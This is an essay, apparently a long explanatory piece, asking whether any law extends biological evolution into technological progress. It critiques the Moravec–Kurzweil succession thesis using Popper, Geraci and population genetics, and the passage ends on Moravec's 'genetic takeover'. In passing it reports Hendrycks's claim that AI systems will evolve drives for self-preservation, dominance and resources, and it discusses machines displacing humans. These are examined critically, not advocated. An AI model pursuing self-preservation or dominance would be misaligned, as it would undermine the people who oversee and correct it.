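# Does any known law carry biological evolution over into technological progress?

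## The objection, and the difference between a law, a mechanism and a trend

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who did his research at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, hold that technological progress continues biological evolution. On their account, evolution produced brains, brains produced tools, and the tools are developing into machines more capable than the people who make them. Moravec published the argument in a 1978 magazine article and then in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil popularised it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and gave it a general principle, the law of accelerating returns, under which the rate of progress of any evolutionary process, biological or technological, rises exponentially. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects artificial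 intelligence (AI) to do everything a human can do by 2029, and he puts the "singularity", when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or direct, at 2045.

Other writers have looked for a single law that covers both biological evolution and technological progress. Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) lists several, from the American historian Henry Adams in 1904 to the physicist Eric Chaisson. Moravec and Kurzweil matter most here because they turned the idea into a promise about machines. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci wrote, in an essay for CenSAMM, a research centre on apocalyptic movements, that Moravec treats the passage from biological to digital life as a natural outcome of Darwinian evolution. Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny".

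### The objection in three steps

One objection to this picture is short enough to number.

1. Biological evolution has known mechanisms, among them natural selection (some heritable variants leave more offspring than others) and genetic drift (chance decides who reproduces).
2. Technological progress has no established law.
3. So nobody can treat the passage from biological evolution to technological progress, and on to machine successors, as assured.

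The objection applies only to the claim that machine successors to humanity are due as the next stage of evolution. Someone can accept all three steps and still expect machines to overtake people within a few years, because of what the machines already do or the money going into them.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "strong" believers in an AI-driven transformation of society, who call it inevitable, from "weak" ones, who call it likely. Their example of a strong believer is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the technical processes that would bring it about. Their weak believer is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought the outcome depended on two conditions, neither of which could be guaranteed in advance. The objection is a serious problem for Vinge's view but barely affects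 Bostrom's.

The difference matters to anyone weighing the risk that machines will displace people. If succession is the next stage of a lawful process, displacement is certain and people can only prepare for it. Karl Popper criticized the same attitude in Marxist politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he attacked the view that politicians should wait for the key predictions and then lessen the "birth pangs" of what is coming anyway. Without a law, the probability of displacement depends partly on what governments and companies choose to do. Fisher and Severini add that states and firms that think human-level AI is certain to arrive have strong reasons to get there first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

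Biological comparisons also appear in arguments about the dangers of AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. A reader who too quickly accepts a law common to biology and technology may also accept this claim, though it needs a separate argument.

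### What each of the three words means

A **law** is a general statement that holds wherever its conditions are met, so one can use it to work out what would happen in cases nobody has observed. In Popper's example, every thread of a given material and thickness has a weight above which it breaks. If that limit is one pound, any such thread will break under a two-pound weight, including one that nobody has spun yet.

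A **mechanism** is a set of parts and activities that together produce a change. After a toilet is flushed, water refills the tank and lifts a float, and the arm on the float closes the valve. Someone who understands this can explain why the tank stops filling and predict what will happen if the float sticks, but they can't predict when the toilet will next be flushed.

A **trend** is a direction or rate of change in a particular stretch of history. For example, a child who is 110 cm tall at five might grow six centimetres a year through primary school. The trend is real, but it lasts only while the bones are growing. Extending it to age thirty-five would wrongly predict a height of 2.9 metres.

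Under these definitions, the objection judges biology and technology by different standards, because step 1 is about mechanisms and step 2 is about laws. Technology has mechanisms too. Engineers copy designs that work and build on them, buyers reward cheaper products, and rivals fear being left behind (Vinge himself, in a 1993 paper, counted the desire for competitive advantage among the forces behind the singularity). Biology lacks the kind of law that step 2 requires of technology. Selection and drift explain how populations change, but no one can deduce from them that some lineage will become cleverer, let alone build computers.

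Holding biology and technology to the same standard removes the objection's contrast between a biology governed by laws and a technology without them. But it weakens Moravec's and Kurzweil's argument more, because if biological evolution never guaranteed its own next stage, technological progress isn't guaranteed by being a continuation of it.

Step 3 also needs a premise, missing from the short version, about what would count as assurance. Either an established law whose conditions hold or a well-understood mechanism whose conditions are sure to last, as with the cistern, would be enough. A better version of the objection is therefore that both histories have mechanisms but neither has an established law of direction, and nobody has shown that the technological mechanisms lead to machine successors under conditions that are sure to last. This objection concerns what people are entitled to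 claim today and does not prove that no such law exists.

### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument about acceleration depends on which curve the speaker means. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time never changes. An S-curve begins almost the same way, then slows and levels off at a limit. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

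All three columns below start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years. The S-curve has a limit of 100 and at first grows at almost the same rate as the exponential. The hyperbola follows the formula 80/(80 − *t*), where *t* is the year. Its first doubling takes forty years, the second twenty and the third ten.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
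| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 16 | 13.9 | 2 |
| 60 | 64 | 39.3 | 4 |
| 70 | 128 | 56.4 | 8 |
| 80 | 256 | 72.1 | no finite value |

For the first thirty years, the exponential and the S-curve would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements. Kurzweil has a long-running dispute about this with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data on complexity went into *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

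An S-curve extended past its data is a trend like any other, not a law. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected the share of users to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current American rate at about 92% and still rising. Modis had prudently called his forecast notional, but the limit he found fitted only the early data.

The word "singularity" suggests the hyperbola. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, whereas Eden derives it from black holes. An exponential has a finite value at every date, however steep it gets, so an exponential law could not produce a mathematical singularity even if it were true.

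People slide between the two shapes easily. Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement on Kurzweil's forecasts, paraphrases him as expecting technological progress to double in fourteen years, then again in seven, "and so on". Doubling times that keep halving add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 + …), after which the quantity would be infinite. Bess offers this as a case of unsustainable exponential growth, but on his wording the growth is hyperbolic. (Equal blocks of progress in ever shorter times would be a different matter, since an ordinary exponential produces those too.)

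### Popper on the single history of life

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* as a series of articles in the 1940s and published it as a book in 1957. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history develops by its own principles toward a fixed end. His main opponents were Marxists, but in section 27 he asks whether there is a law of evolution, and his answer covers the history of both life and society.

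Popper argued that the evolution of life on earth is a unique process. Many laws operate within it, including those of mechanics, chemistry, heredity and, in his view, natural selection, but a description of the course that life took is a single historical statement. A proposed law must be tested on new instances before scientists can take it seriously, and there are no other instances of this process to test it on. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the passage, including Popper's illustration that the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

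Popper conceded that a person might guess a true law from a single case, but objected that nobody could test it. A defender of Moravec and Kurzweil can reply by dividing the one history into many, since separate technologies have their own records of improvement and separate lineages have evolved on separate islands. This seems sound, and a regularity that survived such tests would deserve to be taken seriously. However, the tests would be of technologies and lineages. They would not show whether machines will succeed a whole biosphere, an event that has not yet happened and has no known parallel.

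Popper then distinguished laws from trends. A law is universal in form, while a statement that a trend exists describes what happened at a particular time and place. A trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He thought that historicists had confused the two, and he listed "the intuitive observation of trends such as technical progress" among the things that misled them.

Henry Adams treated a trend as a law. He started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, announced a "Law of Acceleration", extended it to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. That year has passed, and the prediction has not come true.

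*Historical Laws*, a review of Popper, repeatedly questions who held the view he was attacking, and often finds no clear answer. Some people did hold it. Novack, in *Understanding History*, gives the Marxist answer that history has regularities which people can know and use to foresee the future. The objection that Popper had no real opponents has little force in the case of technology. Vinge predicted a singularity while writing that the technical route to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important", which is a nearly pure case of historicism. Two later writers have accused Kurzweil of historicism by name. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, does not dispute Kurzweil's forecasts, only the scientific status that people claim for them. The systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks calls the approach unscientific historicism, then proposes his own dynamic model of the same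 stretch of human and cosmic history.

In his preface, Popper makes a separate argument about knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, but no predictor, human or otherwise, can scientifically predict its own future results, because a society that could state next century's discoveries today would already have made them. So nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on future discoveries.

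This argument rules out knowing in advance what people will discover, but not forecasting how fast they will discover things. A publisher can estimate how many novels will appear next year without being able to write any of them. Kurzweil's law is about rates, so the preface alone does not refute it. But succession requires a particular kind of machine, which may depend on an idea nobody has had yet, and a steady overall rate of progress does not guarantee any particular invention. Predicting the machine from the rate requires the further assumption that computing power, or whatever the curve measures, is enough by itself to produce it.

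### Whether stating the conditions saves the projection

A natural objection is that trends have causes, and someone who knows the causes can project the trend for as long as those causes last. Engineers and town planners do this routinely.

Popper agreed. He wrote that explained trends exist, and that they persist as long as certain initial conditions persist. His example was Marx's trend toward an accumulation of means of production, which nobody should expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He rejected the "absolute trend", one that continues regardless of conditions. He also explained the unconditional, long-range predictions that make science look prophetic. Astronomers can predict an eclipse far ahead because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold. They can know this because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive.

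The reply therefore does defend projection, but in a conditional form: if certain conditions persist, machines will go on improving at this rate. The projection is then only as good as the forecaster's account of those conditions. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom gives two, that current trends in technological development continue and that superintelligence is feasible. Feasibility is a proper condition, but the continuation of current trends just restates the trend without explaining why it should last. A more useful list would include what keeps the improvement going (funding, energy, trained people, buyers, physical room for better designs) and how much of each it needs. Popper recommended testing this by trying to imagine conditions under which one's favourite trend would disappear. He called the historicist's inability to do so a "poverty of imagination".

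Popper's standard may be too strict for ordinary use. No forecast about a society would match an eclipse table, but short-range forecasts with stated conditions are often good enough to act on, and he did not deny that watching trends has practical value. So the reply is compatible with succession being probable, even highly probable, but not with the claim that it is bound to happen.

### Geraci's criticism

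Geraci approaches the same claim of inevitability from the study of religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three, now with scientific authority, in popular books on robotics. According to these books, the biological body learns slowly and dies, a universe of machine intelligence will replace the present order, and people will enter it by copying their minds into machines. A later book with the same main title (Geraci, 2010) extended the study to virtual reality.

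The link with the objection is clearest in Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Geraci writes that in the ancient texts God has ordained the great change in advance, while Moravec and Kurzweil give that role to evolution, which they say moves inexorably toward the singularity. In *Religion among Robots* (2024), Geraci writes that "faith" in inevitable and exponential progress supports the idea of the singularity.

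The forecast could still come true even though it shares its outline with the Book of Revelation, and Geraci says in the 2024 article that he neither supports nor rejects the promises he describes. The parallel offers an explanation of why so many readers accepted that the forecast was inevitable without asking for the law behind it.

In the CenSAMM essay he argues more directly that Kurzweil's extrapolations cannot account for future surprises and ignore economic realities, and that limits on resources, "from bandwidth to metals in the ground", rule out indefinite exponential growth. These points are the strongest part of his case and are concrete examples of Popper's neglected conditions. His remark that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true is weaker, since the same would be true right up until a real apocalypse, and he concedes that measurable progress is better evidence than a prophet's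 dream. His judgment that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s predates ChatGPT and should carry no weight now.

Geraci presses the matter because popular books shape how companies and governments talk about robotics and why they fund it. He wants the religious part of the case to be open to debate along with the technical part.

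## How biological evolution works and what its mechanisms predict

Step 1 of the objection was that biological evolution has known mechanisms. Textbooks usually list four: natural selection, genetic drift, mutation and migration. Each changes how common the variants of a gene are in a population. Biologists can put numbers on all four, and from those numbers we can see what the mechanisms let anyone predict and how far ahead.

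### Selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. First, the members of a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they do unrelated individuals. Third, different variants leave different numbers of offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) restates these conditions and tests them on difficult cases. If long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise more pups, and the pups take after their parents, the next generation will tend to have longer legs.

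Evolution by natural selection requires a trait to be heritable, but it doesn't require fitness (success in leaving offspring) to be heritable, as Lewontin did in 1970. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which height affects reproduction for one generation and then stops affecting it. The offspring inherit height but not fitness, and the population still gets taller.

These conditions describe a single cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, they are enough to specify a process that may explain adaptation and new species, provided the cycle repeats. None of the conditions includes a goal for evolution to reach, so longer legs are an improvement only as long as they help wolves catch prey.

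Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the formula *R* = *h*²*S*. *S* is the difference between the chosen parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes whose effects simply add up. *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose a field of maize averages 200 cm and a breeder uses only plants that average 205 cm as parents. *S* is then 5 cm, and if *h*² is 0.4, *R* is 0.4 × 5 = 2 cm, so the next crop should average 202 cm. The chosen plants owed their other three centimetres to things like good soil and lucky combinations of genes, which their offspring mostly don't inherit.

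The formula is reliable for only about a generation, because heritability is specific to a population and its environment, and selection tends to use up the variation it acts on. A breeder who wants to predict further ahead has to keep measuring heritability.

George Price published a more general equation in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the standard form:

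$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is any trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar marks the population average. The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance on the right is the selection term, which measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. The last term covers transmission. Δ*z* without a bar is the trait difference between a parent and its offspring, and the equation weights each difference by the parent's fitness and then takes the average, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains.

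Suppose a population has equal numbers of two kinds of plant, one 150 cm tall and the other 160 cm. Each short plant leaves one offspring and each tall plant leaves three, so average fitness is 2. The covariance between fitness and height is 5, and dividing it by average fitness gives a rise of 2.5 cm. If the offspring of tall plants are 2 cm shorter than their parents, the transmission term is −3, and dividing it by average fitness gives a drop of 1.5 cm. Average height therefore rises from 155 cm to 156 cm.

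Even the split between the two terms depends partly on convention. Frank describes an alternative form that leaves fitness out of the transmission term. For the same plants, it attributes 2 cm to selection and −1 cm to transmission, but the total is still 1 cm. The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers that form, while Frank sees advantages and disadvantages in each.

The Price equation is a mathematical identity, so its two sides always match if one counts the offspring correctly. It therefore can't explain or predict evolution on its own. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms have causal meaning only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what. Prediction also requires knowing the fitnesses before the organisms reproduce.

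### Drift, mutation and migration

Drift is change in the frequency of gene variants caused by chance differences in reproduction. Ten animals with two copies of each gene carry twenty copies. If ten of these are variant A, and each copy in the next generation is drawn at random from the old ones, the probability of getting exactly ten again is about 18%. The frequency of A will typically move by about eleven percentage points in a single generation, compared with about one point in a population of a thousand.

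Without new mutations, random drift continues until one variant has replaced the other. Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, imagine a thousand populations that each start with equal shares of two equally fit variants. Eventually, about half of the populations will contain only the first variant and half only the second. This predicts the overall split well, but in any one population either variant is equally likely to take over.

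Mutation supplies new variants. It is random in the sense that a mutation's probability is in no way proportional to the advantage it brings (Beatty 1995, *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*), though some stretches of DNA mutate far more often than others. Mutation alone changes the frequencies of variants slowly. If one copy of a gene in 100,000 mutates each generation, it takes about a thousand generations to convert 1% of the copies in a population.

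Migration moves variants between populations and usually makes the populations more alike. If 20% of the gene copies in a valley are variant A, and each generation a tenth of the valley's population is newcomers from a place where A's share is 70%, then A's share in the valley after one generation is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%.

Philosophers disagree about whether these four mechanisms are forces like those in physics. *Forces and Causes in Evolutionary Theory* defends the traditional view that they are. Drift fits the analogy worst, because it has a typical size but no direction.

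### The chance that a new variant takes over

Selection and drift meet in a question that Motoo Kimura answered with a formula. A mutation has just appeared in one individual. What is the probability that every member of the population will eventually carry it? *The Bootstrap Model of Prebiotic Networks of Proteins and Nucleic Acids* uses his result in a simulation of early cells:

$$\mu = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-4Ns}}$$

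*N* is the number of individuals, each with two copies of the gene, and *s* is the advantage that one copy of the variant gives. For a neutral variant the probability is 1/(2*N*), because each of the 2*N* copies has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later ones.

In a population of 1,000, a new neutral variant has a 1/2,000 (0.0005) probability of fixation. With a 1% advantage, the numerator is 1 − *e*^(−0.02), about 0.0198, and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the probability is about 0.02. The advantage makes fixation about forty times more likely, but about 98% of such mutations still disappear. As *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains, a new mutation exists in so few copies that drift can easily eliminate it before selection has much effect.

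Population size matters a great deal:

| New variant | Population of 10 | Population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Neutral | 0.050 | 0.0005 |
| 1% disadvantage | 0.041 | practically zero |

In a population of ten animals, a slightly harmful mutation takes over nearly as often as a slightly helpful one. In large populations, a helpful mutation's probability of taking over is about 2*s*, where *s* is its fitness advantage. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* finds this value under each of several models of population growth.

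The same useful mutation would have to arise about 35 separate times in the population of 1,000 before the odds were better than even that one of them had taken over. Kimura's formula is precise, but it applies only to a variant that already exists and whose advantage is already known. It does not predict when a useful mutation of that kind will first appear, or whether one is possible at all.

### Whether these are laws

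Beatty argues that biology has no laws of its own. Every generalisation about living things, he says, is either really mathematics, physics or chemistry, or is distinctively biological and describes an outcome that evolution happened to produce.

Beatty uses a standard example to show what biological generalisations lack. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is a hundred metres across, and no solid sphere of gold is either. Both statements may be true, but only the first has to be, because that much uranium would exceed its critical mass. Beatty thinks biological generalisations are like the statement about gold in that they may be true, but they don't have to be.

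Under Mendel's first law, half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other. Genes influence this process, and some bias it towards their own transmission, so the even split itself evolved and could evolve away. Beatty calls this the weaker kind of contingency. The stronger kind is that the same starting point and the same selection pressures can lead to different results. The orchids Darwin studied descend from one ancestor and all needed insects to cross-fertilise them, but they evolved very different ways of achieving this, using different parts of the flower. The rule that warm-blooded animals are larger in colder climates has many exceptions for the same reason, since thicker fur or a burrow can keep an animal warm as well as a bigger body can.

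One reply is to write the conditions into the law. Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that organisms with biased genes don't make Mendel's law false. The law may just not apply to them, if its "if" part describes the right kind of organism. Beatty answers that the usual version refers to all sexual organisms and is false as a claim about all of them. A more careful version might list the genes and the chemical reactions that guarantee an even split. He concedes that this could well be a law, but says it would belong to chemistry rather than biology.

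Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, accepts that there are no empirical laws of evolution but argues that evolution still has laws. If initial conditions I made Mendel's rule true, nobody has shown that the generalisation "if I holds, Mendel's rule will hold afterwards" is itself contingent. Sober also thinks that the models in textbooks are laws, although they are mathematical truths. His example is a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, under which the average fitness of a suitable population rises at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness. Such a theorem is established by proof rather than by testing, but biologists do test whether a given population meets its conditions.

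This fits how biologists argue. Kimura held that most evolution at the molecular level is effectively neutral, meaning that population size *N* times the selection coefficient *s* is far below 1 for most variants. His opponents disputed the values, not the formula. Sober borrows a comparison with parachutists, who do not refute the law of free fall because that law covers only bodies acted on by gravity alone.

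Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg argued against this position in *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?* (2011). A mother with 23 strawberries can't divide them equally among her three children without cutting any. They argued that the numbers explain her failure but don't cause it, and that the same is true of a mathematical truth about fitness. Elgin and Sober (2015), in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory*, reply that Lange and Rosenberg had already granted that the strawberry statement describes causes, so it is odd to deny that an explanation built on it is causal. They also note that fitness only makes an outcome more probable, whereas the mother can't succeed at all.

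In *Pragmatic laws*, Mitchell proposes judging generalisations by how stable their conditions are and how strongly those conditions determine the result, rather than sorting them strictly into laws and accidents. *Laws of biological design* offers a counterexample to Beatty's view. The shells of spherical viruses consist of 60*T* protein units, where *T* = *h*² + *hk* + *k*² for whole numbers *h* and *k*. When both equal 1, for example, *T* is 3 and the shell has 180 units. Beatty could fairly reply that this rule is geometry rather than a law of biology.

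Sober's position is the most useful one for Moravec and Kurzweil, because a mathematical truth holds for anything that meets its conditions, alive or not. If tools or ideas vary, pass on their features and multiply at different rates, the theorems apply to them too. In this sense a law could carry over from biology to technology, but only as a conditional statement. Elgin and Sober's basic principle is roughly that if one trait is fitter than another and both are heritable, the difference in fitness will promote the spread of the fitter trait. The principle does not specify which trait is fitter, and it could as easily be the simpler or less intelligent one.

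### A proposed law with a direction

Daniel McShea, a palaeobiologist, and Robert Brandon, a philosopher, both at Duke University, proposed a directional law of evolution, the zero-force evolutionary law, in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. In its special form, the law predicts that diversity and complexity will increase on average in any system with variation and heredity where no selection, other force or constraint acts on them. In its general form, this tendency to increase is always present, though selection and constraints may hold it back or add to it.

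The pickets of a new fence look alike, but over the years each collects its own chips and stains. Separate lineages likewise accumulate different accidental changes and become less alike. McShea and Brandon want this principle to describe what happens in biology when nothing interferes, as Newton's first law does in physics, so that biologists can measure selection as a departure from that baseline.

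Barrett and colleagues think the law fails for a population that starts with equal shares of two variants, because drift will eliminate one of them and so reduce variation without any force. McShea and Brandon had answered in the book that running out of variants is a constraint, so the law doesn't apply. But they also count mutation as a force, so every population is subject to either a force, if it has mutation, or a constraint, if it doesn't, and the law's special form can never apply. Barrett and colleagues argue that if mutation isn't counted as a force, the law can apply but is false, because a population with very rare mutation still drifts from an even split to near-uniformity.

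Whether two populations become more alike also depends on where they start. If their average heights are 3 feet 1 inch and 6 feet 11 inches, and selection pushes each toward a target drawn at random between 3 and 7 feet, they will almost certainly become more alike.

In a review of *Biology's First Law*, Matthen adds everyday counterexamples, such as smoke from a burnt pan, which is concentrated over the stove at first but then spreads evenly through the kitchen. He concludes that the law is clearly false without its clause about constraints and unproven with it.

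Brandon and McShea (2012), in *Four solutions for four puzzles*, reply that Barrett and colleagues misunderstood several crucial points. In a later book, *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, they agree that no system can exist without any constraints, but say the law excludes only constraints that act directly on diversity or complexity. Selection for colour, for example, can leave height free to vary. Even selection on height is allowed, as long as it acts independently in each lineage. This defence seems fair for separate lineages that begin alike, but it is much weaker for variation within a single population, where drift removes variants directly.

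Even if the law is true, "complexity" in it means only the number of different kinds of part, or how much the parts differ. By this measure, a car with a different dent in every panel is more complex than the same car new, though it drives no better. Brandon and McShea separate complexity from adaptation. They think the tendency described by the law pushed complexity upward, but that the actual history of complexity makes sense only if there was also "pretty consistent selection against complexity".

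Other biologists also disagree about the record. According to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, the maximum complexity of living things has risen over geological time, but there is no consensus on why. Proposed explanations include the zero-force law, neutral changes that leave parts unable to work without each other, and selection for specialised parts. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* argues that genomes have mostly shrunk. A record in which maximum complexity rises while genomes often shrink gives little support to a law of progress.

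### Fitness and progress

Fisher's theorem might look like a better candidate because it seems to describe progress. A variance is never negative, so under the theorem selection never lowers average fitness.

However, fitness is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, as Brandon and McShea point out, and the surroundings change. The dinosaurs were well enough adapted until an asteroid or comet struck at the end of the Cretaceous. Tapeworms are fit without a gut, though their ancestors had one. The theorem also gives only the rate at which fitness rises at one moment. Once selection has used up the variance, the rise stops until mutation or migration supplies more variance.

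The longest direct test of these ideas is Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the set-up. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations from a single ancestral strain. Each day the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it regrows a hundredfold in six to seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can thaw them later. To measure fitness, they mix equal amounts of an evolved population and the ancestor and see which grows more over a day.

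The bacteria kept improving over 50,000 generations, although many biologists had expected them to run out of improvements in such constant conditions. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* summarises the result, which comes from Michael Wiser and colleagues. Wiser's team compared two curves that both slow down. One levels off at a limit. (Biologists call it hyperbolic, but it is unrelated to the runaway hyperbolic growth described earlier.) The other is a power law, which keeps rising without limit, and it fitted much better. When the team fitted both curves to early data alone, for instance the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the later measurements.

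The power law also has an explanation. According to *FREQ-Seq2*, a model of the population produces a power law once it includes two effects. First, bacteria in the flask don't pool their genes, so useful mutations in different cells compete and most of them are lost. Second, a mutation tends to help an already fit cell less than it would have helped the ancestor. Popper would have called this an explained trend, and it is probably the most impressive long-range forecast in evolutionary biology.

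The power law also predicts that evolution slows down, because fitness grows by the same factor each time the elapsed time doubles. If fitness grows by some factor between generations 5,000 and 10,000, it takes until generation 20,000 to grow by that factor again, and until generation 40,000 the time after that. This evidence comes from one species in a flask, and evolution might behave differently in a richer environment. Still, anyone who thinks that evolution inherently speeds up has to explain why it slows down where it has been observed most closely.

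The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic interrupted it, according to *The stagnation paradox*. The bacteria had become better at outcompeting their ancestors in a shared flask, but the paper notes that higher relative fitness doesn't imply faster growth for a strain on its own. It cites an earlier finding that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows separately, though the cells are larger.

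The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* ordinarily can't use in these conditions. After fifteen years and more than 30,000 generations, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it. Their descendants came to dominate the population and then diversified. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after thirty years this population was still the only one of the twelve to have evolved the ability. They argue that the innovation depended on a lineage keeping its potential to adapt until competition in the flask had died down.

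With data from the first 20,000 generations, a biologist could have predicted the later fitness of these populations well. But the fitness curve describes only the rate of improvement, so it could not have predicted that one population would start eating citrate, the change that mattered most to its later history.

### Contingency, convergence and intelligence

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a tape that would end differently each time it was replayed, with human beings among the unlikely endings. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way this can happen. Some mutations help only in cells that already carry certain others, so the order of mutations matters, and an early accident can make one evolutionary path possible and rule out another.

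Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, argues in *Evolution* that evolution is as predictable as any other science. His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms that diverged very early, each evolved a rotating motor to drive a tail. Species in both groups also have similar adaptations to extreme heat and very salty water. Well-known examples in larger organisms include the camera-like eye, which vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately.

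The two sides partly address different questions. Gould accepted that laws of nature set broad channels for evolution but thought the details within them were open, whereas Conway Morris emphasises how narrow the channels are. Experiments have found evidence for both views. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations repeatedly evolved in the same ways, but also that the value of many mutations depended on earlier ones. Similarly, all twelve populations in Lenski's experiment gained fitness, but only one evolved the ability to eat citrate.

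Whether evolution tends to lead to machine successors depends on whether it tends to produce a species that builds technology. Convergence gives some evidence that it favors cleverness in general, since crows, octopuses and dolphins evolved problem-solving abilities independently. It gives much less evidence for technology, because only the human lineage has gone on to build machines, and one case can't show whether the result was typical. Even if such species were very rare, people would still find themselves on a planet where one had evolved.

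Some scientists think that human-like intelligence required several "hard steps", each unlikely to occur in the time available. If three steps each had a one-in-ten chance, all three would happen on one suitable planet in a thousand. The evidence that a step was hard is weak, because it is usually only that the step happened once. A step can also be unique because the first lineage to take it left no room for a second, or because the conditions for it arrived late. Telling whether a step was hard is difficult even in the laboratory. Researchers studying the citrate-eating bacteria have twelve parallel populations and frozen samples of their ancestors, and they still had to work hard to find out why the change took so long.

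Human language is one supposed hard step in evolution. On a view associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, a single mutation gave humans the capacity for it. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* applies Kimura's method to this idea and finds no support for it. That result counts against a single mutation, but it doesn't make a gradual origin likely, because each small step would also have to be useful when it arose. If language helps only those who have someone to talk to, the first carriers of a mutation gain little, and the mutation is more easily lost.

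So nobody knows whether human-like intelligence was probable, even on a planet that already had animals. Conway Morris may be right that evolution is channelled toward certain designs. If he is, forecasters could use that knowledge of which designs work on Earth, but the same would have to be established separately for machines. Biologists currently have a set of tested mechanisms and some good short-range predictions, with Lenski's curve as a rare longer-range one. None of this contains a law of advance that could carry over to technology.

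## Moravec's argument that machines take over from genes

Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that heredity can move from one carrier to another, and that it is doing so now. His argument does not require evolution to have a built-in direction. People inherit genes, but they also rely on a growing stock of knowledge in brains, libraries and computers. Sooner or later, Moravec wrote, machines will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. He predicted that human DNA "will find itself out of a job" when culture passes from one generation of machines to the next.

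Moravec called this replacement of genes by machines a genetic takeover. He compared generations of robots with stages of animal evolution to work out the order in which machines would gain their abilities, and extended a curve of computing power per dollar to work out the dates. The takeover, the comparison and the curve could each be wrong even if the other two are right.

### From clay to DNA

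The idea of a takeover came from Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, who proposed in the 1960s that the first things to evolve on earth were crystals of clay. Moravec applied the takeover idea to machines in a 1987 conference talk, published as *Human Culture* (1989), and in the opening pages of *Mind Children*.

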